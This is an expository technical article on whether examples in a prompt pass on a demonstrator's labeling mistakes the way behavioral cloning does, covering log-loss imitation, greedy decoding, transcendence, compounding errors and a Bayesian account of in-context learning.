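# Do examples in a prompt pass on the demonstrator's mistakes the way behavioral cloning does?

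## What it means for an example to pass on a mistake

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. People often teach a model a task by giving it demonstrations, which are instances of the task paired with answers. The person or model that supplied the answers is the demonstrator. Whether the model repeats the demonstrator's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake and on how the demonstrations reach the model.

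For example, a software company might want to sort customer messages into billing, faults and cancellations. A reviewer labels twenty messages and gets four wrong. The company trains one copy of a language model on the labeled messages. It leaves a second copy unchanged and puts the same labeled messages in its prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, followed by a new, unlabeled message. Both copies then sort the next thousand messages. Either copy may repeat the reviewer's errors, and the two may do so in different ways.

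### Two uses of the same examples

The first copy has gone through fine-tuning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, defines fine-tuning as updating the weights of a pre-trained model on a dataset specific to the task. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its behavior, and a pre-trained model has already learned to predict a large body of general text. Fine-tuning usually takes thousands of examples, far more than the twenty here, but each example works the same way. The procedure adjusts the weights so that the reviewer's label becomes more probable after that message. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of model training, describes the step as raising the probability of the token the expert wrote. The step is the same for the four wrong labels as for the sixteen right ones.

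Researchers who built controllers from the logged actions of human operators already called this behavioral cloning. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) define it as learning a direct mapping from situation to action, usually by standard supervised learning. They contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the goal behind the demonstrator's actions instead of copying the actions themselves. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) applies the term to language models, with the prompt as the situation and the demonstrator's response as the action, so supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is a case of behavioral cloning.

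The second copy learns in context, so its weights stay fixed and the twenty examples affect it only as text before the new message. Brown and colleagues describe such a prompt as "a form of task specification" and deliberately leave open whether the model learns a new task from it or recognizes one it met in pre-training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, leans toward recognition, presenting in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge the model already has. The difference matters a great deal for errors. If the examples mostly serve to identify a task the model already knows, they may still do so with four of the twenty labels wrong. If the model has to learn the sorting rule from the examples alone, it has no other information with which to correct the wrong labels.

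A developer can easily use the same examples in a prompt and for fine-tuning. OpenAI advises developers to start with no examples, then put a couple in the prompt, and fine-tune only if neither works.

Either way, the model produces probabilities, and a decoding method turns them into an answer. Suppose the model gives a message 80 percent for "cancellation" and 20 percent for "billing". Sampling chooses each answer as often as its probability indicates, so it returns "billing" one time in five. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable answer, so it returns "cancellation" every time. With greedy decoding, a reviewer's errors can therefore affect the model's probabilities without changing its output.

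### Slips, consistent errors and incompetence

Two reviewers can each mislabel four of twenty customer messages for different reasons. One knows the categories well but hits the wrong key on four unrelated messages. These are slips, which are occasional, random errors by someone who usually gets that kind of case right. The other reviewer never hits a wrong key, but files four messages under billing because the customers want to cancel over a disputed charge. The company counts these as cancellations. This is a consistent error, one the demonstrator makes every time, or almost every time, in a given kind of case.

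The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, draws a similar distinction based on intention. In a slip, the plan is fine but the action doesn't follow it, as when a physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. In what he calls a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is inadequate, as when a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney problems. A learner has access only to the pattern of labels, not to intentions, so the two ways of dividing errors can give different results. Reason stresses that human errors take recurrent and predictable forms. If the "billing" and "cancellation" buttons are side by side and the reviewer keeps hitting the wrong one, Reason would call each case a slip, but to a learner the slips would form a consistent error.

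Statisticians make the distinction with error rates. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the theory for tasks with two labels. In the simplest model, random classification noise, every label flips independently with the same probability $\eta$, which stays below one half. Other models let the rate vary with the case or with the true label, and some allow it to exceed one half for some cases. Diochnos gives the example of labels from an earlier model, which may be wrong more often than right where that model has a systematic bias.

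One half matters because above it the wrong label is more common than the right one. (With three labels, the right label can still lead with 40 percent if the errors split evenly between the other two.) For the reviewer with the clumsy fingers, $\eta$ is about 0.2 on every kind of message. For the reviewer with the wrong rule, it is 1 on cancellations over a disputed charge and 0 on everything else. Both average 0.2, but more labels help only against slips, because the right answer becomes clearer as examples accumulate. More labels from the reviewer with the wrong rule add support for that rule. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) suggests that in crowd labeling, random human errors are probably easy to fix, while errors on examples that people find hard to classify seem harder.

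An incompetent reviewer, who doesn't know the company's categories and simply guesses, will get about thirteen of the twenty labels wrong and won't be reliable on any kind of message. The other two reviewers are competent, and a consistent error is hard to spot partly because sixteen good labels surround it. A high error count doesn't prove that the labels are useless, though. If someone marks every billing message as a fault and every fault as billing, nearly all of these flipped labels may be wrong, but they still separate the two groups perfectly, and anyone who knows about the swap can undo it.

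"Correct" has to mean correct by the standard of whoever sets the task, because the demonstrator's intention doesn't always reveal a mistake. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), a robotics paper, separates the ideal action a teacher meant to show from the imperfect action the teacher showed. That distinction works for slips, where the reviewer meant "cancellation" but clicked "billing". It doesn't work for the reviewer with the wrong rule, who meant to click "billing", because that label is wrong only by the company's rule.

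### What a learner can do with flawed examples

A learner that has seen the reviewer's twenty labels can make errors at the same rate as the reviewer, follow the majority pattern, rely on its own knowledge, or treat the error as the rule.

Reproducing the error rate is the most literal kind of imitation. If the reviewer made scattered slips on about one message in five, a learner that imitates in this way also gets about one new message in five wrong.

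A learner that takes the majority pattern finds the rule that fits most of the examples and drops the exceptions. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe this for programs that learn to fly a simulated aircraft from a human pilot's log. The log contains spurious actions caused by inattention and inconsistency, and the learning program appears to prune them as it simplifies its rules, which they call a "clean-up effect". Greedy decoding has a similar effect. A model that has learned the reviewer's 80–20 split exactly, and always outputs the more probable label, makes no slips. So the statement in *What Broke & Why* that an imitator can at best become as good as its demonstrator is too strong for slips. It fits consistent errors better, because on cancellations over a disputed charge the majority label is wrong, and dropping the exceptions doesn't correct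 it.

Even there, a pre-trained learner can avoid the mistake by relying on its prior, meaning what it expects about the task before it sees any demonstration. The prior may well include the ordinary meaning of "cancel my account", in which case the learner can take the format and the list of categories from the examples and use its prior to choose the labels. But suppose the company has an unusual, deliberate rule that a request to pause an account counts as a cancellation. A learner that favors its prior over the examples will override the correct labels for those messages as readily as it overrides wrong ones.

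Lastly, the learner may generalize the error into a rule. It might infer from four cancellations filed under billing that "anything that mentions a charge is billing". It would then mislabel messages the reviewer would have labeled correctly, such as a fault report that mentions a charge in passing, and so perform worse than its demonstrator. Slips can also have this effect if the learner finds an accidental feature that the four messages share.

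These responses are easy to confuse when looking only at a learner's behavior. If the reviewer makes a consistent error, a learner that reproduces the error rate and one that takes the majority pattern behave alike, because the reviewer's error rate on the affected messages is 100 percent. They differ on occasional slips, at least when outputs are sampled, because only the first learner reproduces them. A learner that has extended the error into a wider rule can be detected only by testing messages just outside the kind that the reviewer got wrong.

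### Measuring error transmission

Error transmission is how much more often the learner gives the demonstrator's wrong answer after flawed demonstrations than after correct ones. For a new input $x$,

$$T(x) = P(w \mid x, D_{\text{flawed}}) - P(w \mid x, D_{\text{correct}})$$

where $w$ is the wrong answer the demonstrator would give to $x$, $D_{\text{flawed}}$ is the set of demonstrations with the errors in it, and $D_{\text{correct}}$ is the same set with the errors put right. Averaging $T$ over many new inputs gives a single figure. Zero means that the errors made no difference to how often the learner gives that answer.

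Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, so reporting how far it falls would be simpler but wouldn't show whether a model repeats the demonstrator's mistake. Suppose the reviewer has filed every cancellation over a disputed charge under billing, and the company then tests two models, A and B, on 100 new cancellations of this kind. The numbers here are invented.

| | Cancellation (correct) | Billing (the reviewer's error) | Fault |
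|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, correct examples | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Model A, flawed examples | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Model B, flawed examples | 50 | 26 | 24 |

Accuracy falls by 40 points for both. Model A has picked up the reviewer's error, since all of its lost answers went to billing, and its $T$ is 0.40. Model B's lost answers are split evenly between billing and faults, a wrong label the reviewer never gave these messages. Its $T$ is still 0.20, because a model that makes errors of all kinds will sometimes give the reviewer's answer. $T$ is therefore most informative when compared with the rise in another wrong answer, which is zero for model A and 0.20 for model B. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a paper on software agents that repeat failed actions, similarly compares the failed action with a fixed set of alternatives that includes the correct action and two other wrong ones, so that a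 general rise in copying from the context cancels out.

With only two labels, there is only one possible wrong answer, so on the messages the reviewer gets wrong, the fall in accuracy equals the rise in the reviewer's answer. To tell confusion from a copied error, an experimenter also has to check the messages the reviewer gets right, where confusion would lower accuracy but a narrowly copied error would not. If the reviewer's mistakes are scattered slips, nobody can predict which wrong answer the reviewer would have given to a new message, or whether there would have been one. The experimenter then has to use the total rise in wrong answers in place of $T$, and it should stay near zero if the learner has filtered out the slips.

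The closest published measure is the "biased reasoning rate" in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). It measures how often a model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt biases it toward that answer, minus how often it picks the same answer without the bias, to exclude cases where it would have done so by chance. In one of the tests, the prompt shows the model a mislabeled example and then asks the same question again. This tests whether the model repeats a label it has just seen, which is narrower than whether it gives the wrong label to a new message of the same kind. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) instead measures the effect of a biased prompt by the drop in accuracy, which counts every wrong answer, not just the one the prompt suggested.

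The baseline for $T$ is a prompt with correct examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some correct demonstrations lower accuracy. If the baseline were a prompt with no examples, we could mistake that drop for an effect of the errors.

Decoding also affects $T$. If model A gave each of the 100 messages the same probabilities, 50 percent for cancellation and 46 for billing, greedy decoding would output "cancellation" every time. $T$ would be 0.40 if measured on probabilities but zero if measured on greedy output. A slightly larger shift toward billing would change all 100 greedy answers to "billing".

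### Why it matters to someone who directs a model by example

Examples in a prompt are instructions. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide lists "examples of correct responses" alongside tone and goals as things a developer's instructions can contain, and the software developer Simon Willison calls examples the most powerful prompting tip he knows. He also quotes OpenAI's advice for its reasoning models, which says that examples that conflict with the rest of the prompt may produce poor results. A mislabeled example creates such a conflict, usually without its writer knowing.

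How much this should worry the company depends on how its model responds to the mistakes. If the model follows the majority pattern, the company can tolerate a careless reviewer but not a confidently mistaken one. If the model falls back on its own knowledge, even the mistaken reviewer does little harm, but the company will struggle to teach the model a house rule by example. If the model adopts errors as rules, a second person needs to check all twenty labels, because the reviewer who filed those four cancellations under billing would approve them again. The same uncertainty applies to labels that people write to oversee a model.

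## How behavioral cloning reproduces a demonstrator's errors

Behavioral cloning is easier to analyze than in-context learning because we know what quantity it minimizes and can work out which model minimizes it. That quantity measures how much the model's actions differ from the demonstrator's, whether or not the demonstrator's were correct.

### The objective and its minimizer

Let $x_i$ be a situation, such as a customer message, and $a_i$ the action the demonstrator took in it, such as the label a reviewer gave the message. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ to each action in each situation. Cloning with the logarithmic loss, or log loss, searches the policies the model can represent for the one that minimizes

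$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

Each term is near zero when the policy gives the recorded action a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability falls. In a task with many steps, the sum covers every step of every demonstration. Language models learn to predict text by minimizing the same loss, as Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024).

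Suppose the demonstrator takes action $a$ in situation $x$ with probability $\pi_D(a \mid x)$. As demonstrations accumulate, the average loss in that situation approaches

$$\sum_a \pi_D(a \mid x) \log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid x)} = H(\pi_D) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi_D)$ measures how much the demonstrator's choices vary in that situation, and it does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the demonstrator's, including the probability of each error.

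Training penalizes a clone for being more accurate than its demonstrator. Take a task with two labels and a demonstrator who picks the right one 90 percent of the time. A clone that assigns the right label a probability of 90 percent has an average loss of 0.33. A clone that assigns it 99 percent would make far fewer errors, but its average loss is 0.47, because it assigns only 1 percent to the wrong labels that make up a tenth of the data.

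The result assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to represent the demonstrator's policy. Given that flexibility, Foster and colleagues show that the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's behavior and the demonstrator's (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, even if the demonstrator acts partly at random. With little data, a clone can do worse than its demonstrator. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that a learner with no restriction on its policy minimizes log loss by copying the observed frequency of each action in each situation. If a message occurs once in the data and the reviewer slipped on it, such a learner repeats the slip every time it sees that message. At a slip rate of 10 percent, the majority of three independent labels for that message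 would be wrong only about 3 percent of the time. Neural networks pool evidence across similar messages, so they can get some of this benefit without repeated labels. Finding out how much of a reviewer's noise a fine-tuned language model picks up requires measurement.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* derives the standard loss from the goal of matching the actions the demonstrator intended. Only the recorded actions are available, so training uses those instead.

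### What greedy decoding removes

This example uses invented numbers for a reviewer with both kinds of fault. Cancellations over a disputed charge make up 15 percent of messages, and the reviewer wrongly files 90 percent of these under billing. On the other 85 percent of messages, the reviewer makes a mistake 10 percent of the time. The overall error rate is $0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.85 \times 0.1 = 0.22$.

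| Error rate | Reviewer | Clone, sampled | Clone, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed-charge cancellations (15% of messages) | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| All other messages (85%) | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Overall | 22% | 22% | 15% |

Both clone columns are based on the assumption that the clone has learned the reviewer's distribution exactly. Greedy decoding removes the slips, so the remaining 15 percent is all consistent error.

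Greedy decoding makes the consistent error worse. The reviewer got one in ten disputed-charge cancellations right, and the greedy clone gets none right. If a clone trained on corrected labels would make no errors on these messages, error transmission on them is 0.9 with sampling and 1 with greedy decoding. But overall accuracy rises from 78 to 85 percent, so a company that tracked only accuracy would see only an improvement.

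Sampling at an intermediate temperature $\tau$, between 0 and 1, raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one, which shifts probability toward the most likely answer. With two labels and $\tau = 0.5$, the clone in this example errs about 16 percent of the time, so a moderate reduction in temperature removes most of the slips.

### When a clone outperforms everyone it learned from

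*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this effect lets a model beat all of its demonstrators. In its setting, several demonstrators label the same kinds of input, with one chosen at random for each example. The clone that minimizes the loss then learns the average of the demonstrators' distributions. If it samples from that average, its expected score is the average of their scores, so it can't beat the best of them.

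Low-temperature sampling can beat every demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does so at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the greedy clone does. Greedy decoding here works as a vote and picks the answer with the most support. If three reviewers each misunderstand a different category, the other two outvote each mistake. The vote can't correct a mistake that all three share, such as filing disputed-charge cancellations under billing.

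A clone can be more accurate than a single demonstrator if the demonstrator's errors are random. The proof covers a demonstrator who gives the correct answer with probability $1-\rho$ and otherwise picks uniformly from all possible answers. Suppose there are ten answers, one of them correct, and $\rho$ is 0.8. The correct answer then comes up 28 percent of the time and each wrong one 8 percent. A greedy clone, which always gives the answer it rates most likely, is therefore always right if trained on enough of this data, although the demonstrator is wrong 72 percent of the time. This works only because the errors are spread out. If they all fell on one wrong answer, that answer would come up 72 percent of the time and the clone would always give it.

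In the paper's main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human chess games from Lichess. Each model's training data came only from players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and included no boards, rules or player ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, which gave it a rating on the same scale as the players. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

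Most of the gain came from a few positions. In games by the 1000-capped model, the low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent at temperature 1. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder at a key moment, and that a vote removes these blunders because different players make different ones.

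*Transcendence* explains the 1500-capped model's failure to improve on its data by arguing that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. On this account, the difference between 1500 and 2000 is mostly shared misunderstanding, which a vote can't remove. As this explanation predicts, moves in common positions varied less in the higher-capped data. But the experiment doesn't rule out that a small network playing without access to the board may also have reached its own limit at around 1500.

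Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this kind of improvement skill denoising and say it requires the demonstrators' errors to be uncorrelated. They tested it with invented facts about fictional entities, which a pre-trained model (GPT-2) couldn't already know. Each simulated demonstrator knew a random share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, drawn independently of the other demonstrators' beliefs. With 100 demonstrators who were each right about 20 percent of the facts, the greedy clone answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. At temperature 1, the clone's accuracy stayed close to that of a single demonstrator.

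Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and their taxonomy includes two more ways a model can outperform its sources. In skill selection, people write more about what they know, so the correct answer dominates the data on each topic even if most people would get it wrong when asked. In skill generalization, the model combines facts from different people to answer questions none of them could. With a single demonstrator, only slips count as uncorrelated errors, and neither skill selection nor skill generalization helps much when one reviewer has to label every message, including the kind they misunderstand.

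### Errors the demonstrator never made

A clone is never a perfect copy, and its own deviations are a second source of error. When each message arrives independently of the last, a deviation causes one wrong label. In a task with many steps, such as steering a car or writing a program, each action changes the situation for the next one. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this breaks a standard assumption of supervised learning, that inputs have the same distribution in use as in training. One steering deviation can put the car somewhere the demonstrator never drove, where the clone has no examples to follow.

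They show that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon $H$, the number of steps in the task. Rajaraman and colleagues give a short argument for this. Say the clone departs from the demonstrator's action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and after its first departure it is lost and scores nothing for the rest of the run. The first departure comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

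$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a ten-step task loses about 0.05 steps on average and a hundred-step task about 4.9, so a task ten times as long loses roughly ninety times as much. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no learning method avoids this quadratic growth in every environment, even if the demonstrator can show the learner what to do in situations the learner's own actions lead to.

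Foster and colleagues found assumptions under which the growth disappears. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy, $\pi_D$ the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ the clone's. For cloning with log loss they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent and $n$ is the number of demonstrated runs. The horizon doesn't appear. The proof looks at whole runs instead of single steps: it uses the probability that clone and demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run, which is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions.

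The bound can still depend on the horizon $H$ through $R$ and $|\Pi|$. If a run earns one reward at the end, as when a proof is either right or wrong, $R$ stays fixed regardless of the run's length. If every step earns its own reward, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows linearly. The number of policies need not grow with $H$ when the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ also grows with $H$, which restores the quadratic bound and reconciles this result with the earlier ones.

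The bound above also requires a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. For one who sometimes slips, the guaranteed loss generally falls with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. The model must also be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. When it can't, next-token prediction with log loss may again amplify errors, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that efficient algorithms can reduce this amplification only up to a point. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss didn't grow with the horizon. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear. Whether large language models accumulate errors over long tasks is a separate empirical question.

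### A good copy of a bad demonstrator

All of these bounds limit $J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi)$, the clone's loss relative to the demonstrator. None of them limits how bad the demonstrator is, and Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator's policy "is not assumed to be optimal". If $\pi^*$ is the policy the demonstrator ought to have followed, the full shortfall has two parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_D)\big] + \big[J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

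More data shrinks the second bracket but not the first. The sampled clone of our reviewer has a second bracket of zero and still mislabels 22 percent of messages. Under the strongest guarantee, a demonstrator who is wrong in exactly the same way every time is even the easiest to copy, because a deterministic policy takes the least data to copy.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, measure the clone against $\pi^*$ instead. Their demonstrator follows $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise takes an action from a noise distribution. Greedy decoding is enough to correct these slips in a one-step task, but it may not be over many steps. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed to learn from recorded runs grows like $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ for a task of $H$ steps. At a slip rate of 10 percent, that factor is about 3.5 for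 ten steps, 240 for fifty and 46,000 for a hundred. The bound holds even if the learner knows the slip rate and the noise distribution.

A rough intuition is that an early slip can take the rest of a run off course, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do late in a run that has gone well. If the demonstrator has a 10 percent chance of slipping at each step, only about one fifty-step run in 190 is free of slips.

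Sriraman and colleagues' remedy is to let the learner act and to ask the noisy demonstrator what it would do at each step the learner reaches. The demonstrator's errors then no longer determine which situations the learner gets advice on, and the number of runs required grows no faster than the square of the horizon. In one experiment, small transformers learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate sums. The demonstrator was an almost perfect model that the experimenters corrupted with probability 0.2 at each token, and after its first error every later token was random. Ordinary cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. The usual form of on-policy distillation, in which a student model samples its own text and a teacher model scores it, also learned nothing, but a version in which the student always wrote its most probable token reached perfect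 accuracy.

This method still has to distinguish noise from intention. When the slip rate and noise distribution are unknown, Sriraman and colleagues assume that $\pi^*$ is deterministic and that $\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$, where $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the slip rate and $\rho$ is the largest share of the noise on any one action. If the noise is spread over many actions, the demonstrator can slip most of the time and the learner can still recover the right policy. If all the noise is on one action, $\rho$ is 1 and the slip rate has to stay below one half, because otherwise the wrong action could be more common than the right one. A reviewer who files 90 percent of disputed-charge cancellations under billing is well above that limit.

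### What it takes to correct a demonstrator

Robotics researchers have built many methods that aim to outperform imperfect demonstrators. All of them have to add information or an assumption, because observed behavior alone doesn't determine the demonstrator's goal, however skilled the demonstrator is.

One kind of added information is a ranking of demonstrations from worse to better, which a learner can use to estimate what counts as success. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) produce the ranking without asking people to rank anything. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random action mixed in, and ranks runs with less noise higher. From the ranked runs it learns a reward function, a formula that scores situations, and then trains a new policy by reinforcement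 learning to maximize that score.

D-REX needs an environment where the policy can practice, and it assumes that the demonstrator beats random behavior and that more noise means worse performance. With a half-trained program as the demonstrator, it beat the best demonstration on eight of nine simulated robot and Atari tasks. In Beam Rider, the demonstrations averaged 1,524 points, the plain clone 1,269 and D-REX 7,220. These figures come from the best of three training runs. In Pong, D-REX did much worse than the clone, and in Q*bert it found a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points.

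The noise assumption suits a demonstrator who has the right approach but carries it out clumsily. It is less suited to one who makes a consistent error. If a demonstrator always takes an unnecessary detour, adding noise would make the detour less regular. The detour would then be most common in the runs with the least noise, which D-REX ranks highest, and the learned reward function could end up rewarding it.

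**Nearby actions.** *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* needs neither rankings nor practice in the environment. Its method, Counter-BC, surrounds each recorded action with a set of counterfactual actions, which are the actions within a distance $\Delta$ that the demonstrator might have meant. Training then favors a policy that chooses confidently from these sets. Because a network tends to act similarly in similar situations, the policy learns a simple pattern that stays close to the demonstrations without having to match any of them. At $\Delta = 0$ the method is ordinary cloning, and with a very large $\Delta$ it can ignore the demonstrations.

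Counter-BC requires the designer to choose $\Delta$, which means guessing how large the demonstrator's errors are. The demonstrators must also share one intention, and the distance between two actions has to reflect how similar they are. It does for the speed of a robot's joint, where a slightly wrong movement is close to the right one, but there is no comparable distance between "billing" and "cancellation". Even with a robot, Counter-BC is unlikely to correct a demonstrator who always aims slightly to the left, because those demonstrations already form a simple, consistent pattern.

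**Critiques.** A score or a ranking can show that an action was poor, but not what was wrong with it. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) label every recorded action with a short text on how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how the movement should change. They fine-tune a language model to produce these texts from a situation and an action, then use the model to train the policy. They penalize the policy when its action makes the text attached to the expert's action less likely. This method outperformed earlier ways of learning from mixed data on eight simulated control tasks.

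The correction comes from knowledge somebody already had. The method needs a set of demonstrations already marked as expert, although it tolerates some mistakes in the marking. It also needs a program for each task that writes the texts from features such as the distance to an object or the state of the gripper. Whoever writes that program has to know what a good action looks like. For the customer messages, someone would have to write down that a cancellation over a disputed charge is a cancellation, and the company could then use that rule to correct the labels directly.

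When several people supply demonstrations, recording who supplied each one takes little effort and can help separate good work from bad. *REALM* (2026) uses this record to fine-tune language models. It treats each label as either the right answer or a uniformly random guess, and estimates from the labels how often each annotator guesses. This is a reasonable model of carelessness, but a poor one for a reviewer whose wrong labels are all "billing".

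In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) allow the bad behavior to have its own pattern. They assume that all demonstrators mix the same good policy with the same bad one in different proportions, and they train a classifier to predict who produced each action. The classifier lets them give higher scores to actions typical of the more skilled demonstrators, and the learner practices in the environment to maximize those scores. In simulated control tasks, this worked about as well as training on the good demonstrations alone, even when every demonstrator acted well only 5 to 15 percent of the time.

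The demonstrators have to differ in skill, because the classifier cannot detect an error that all of them make equally often. Even when they do differ, the classifier can only sort the actions into two groups. It cannot tell which group is good, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would explain the same records equally well. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert about a few actions, and a single answer can be enough to identify the good group.

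## In-context learning as inference about the demonstrator

A prompted model receives the same labels as a fine-tuned one but is not trained to reproduce them. According to the best-developed theory of in-context learning, the model in effect infers from the prompt what kind of process produced the examples and predicts what that process would write next. For the customer messages, that process includes the reviewer, so the theory also applies when the reviewer makes mistakes.

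### Averaging over possible tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that pre-training rewards a model for recognizing the hidden type of a document, which they call its concept. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that recognizes a biography from its opening predicts the rest better. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Ordinary documents don't look like this list, but the step from name to nationality in a biography explains it well.

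Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $x$ the new input and $\theta$ a possible task, including the habits of whoever is doing it. The prediction is then

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D, x), \qquad p(\theta \mid D, x) \propto p(\theta)\, p(D, x \mid \theta)$$

The Bayesian prediction is a weighted average of what each possible task predicts. By Bayes' rule, a task's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the prompt. If the examples are independent once the task is fixed, the probability of the prompt is a product with one factor per example. So if one task gives every example a slightly lower probability than another task does, its weight relative to the other shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

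Xie and colleagues prove that a model's greedy (most probable) prediction approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate. The proof assumes that the model has learned its pre-training distribution exactly, that the demonstrated task is among the concepts in that distribution, and that each example provides more information about the task than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. It also assumes that the documents come from hidden Markov models, simple text generators that move at random between hidden states. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a paper on Hume and causal learning, rightly cautions that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

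In the proof, the "best possible" prediction is the best guess at the demonstrator's answer, because the test answer comes from the same source as the demonstrations. If the reviewer always files disputed-charge cancellations under billing, the optimal prediction is "billing". The inputs also provide evidence about the task. Twenty customer messages, each followed by a category name, identify a sorting task even if several labels are wrong. Xie and colleagues show that longer examples reduce the error even when the possible tasks are hard to tell apart.

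### How many wrong labels it takes

Suppose someone labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a learner of this kind has only two hypotheses: the person means to give true labels, or means to give flipped ones. Under either hypothesis, the person slips 10 percent of the time. Flipped labels are rare in ordinary text, so the prior odds are 999 to 1 for true labels. A wrong label has a probability of 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second, so each wrong label divides the odds by 9, and each right label multiplies them by 9.

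| Wrong labels seen, with no right ones | Odds for true labels | Probability of a correct next label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 111 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 12 to 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 1.4 to 1 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.15 to 1 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.02 to 1 | 11% |

The first two wrong labels barely affect the prediction, but the fourth reverses it. Four correct examples would have left the chance of a wrong answer at 10 percent, so error transmission after four wrong examples is 0.69 with sampling and 1 with greedy decoding.

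Two wrong labels among ten have almost no effect. There are six more right labels than wrong ones, so the odds for true labels rise by a factor of $9^6$, or about 530,000. A demonstrator who mislabels 10 percent of reviews has only one chance in 6,561 of ever having given four more wrong labels than right ones, however many reviews they label. Even if the demonstrator mislabeled 40 percent, the odds would eventually strongly favor true labels, because most labels would still be right.

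So this learner ignores scattered slips and quickly adopts a consistent error, even one that affects only one kind of case. For the reviewer who files disputed-charge cancellations under billing, assume the same prior odds of 999 to 1 for the company's rule over the reviewer's. There are three categories, so if slips fall evenly on the two wrong ones, the company's rule gives "billing" a probability of 5 percent on these messages, while the reviewer's rule gives it 90 percent. Each "billing" label on these messages now divides the odds by 18, and after four the reviewer's rule leads by 105 to 1. The sixteen correct labels don't change the odds, because both rules predict them equally well.

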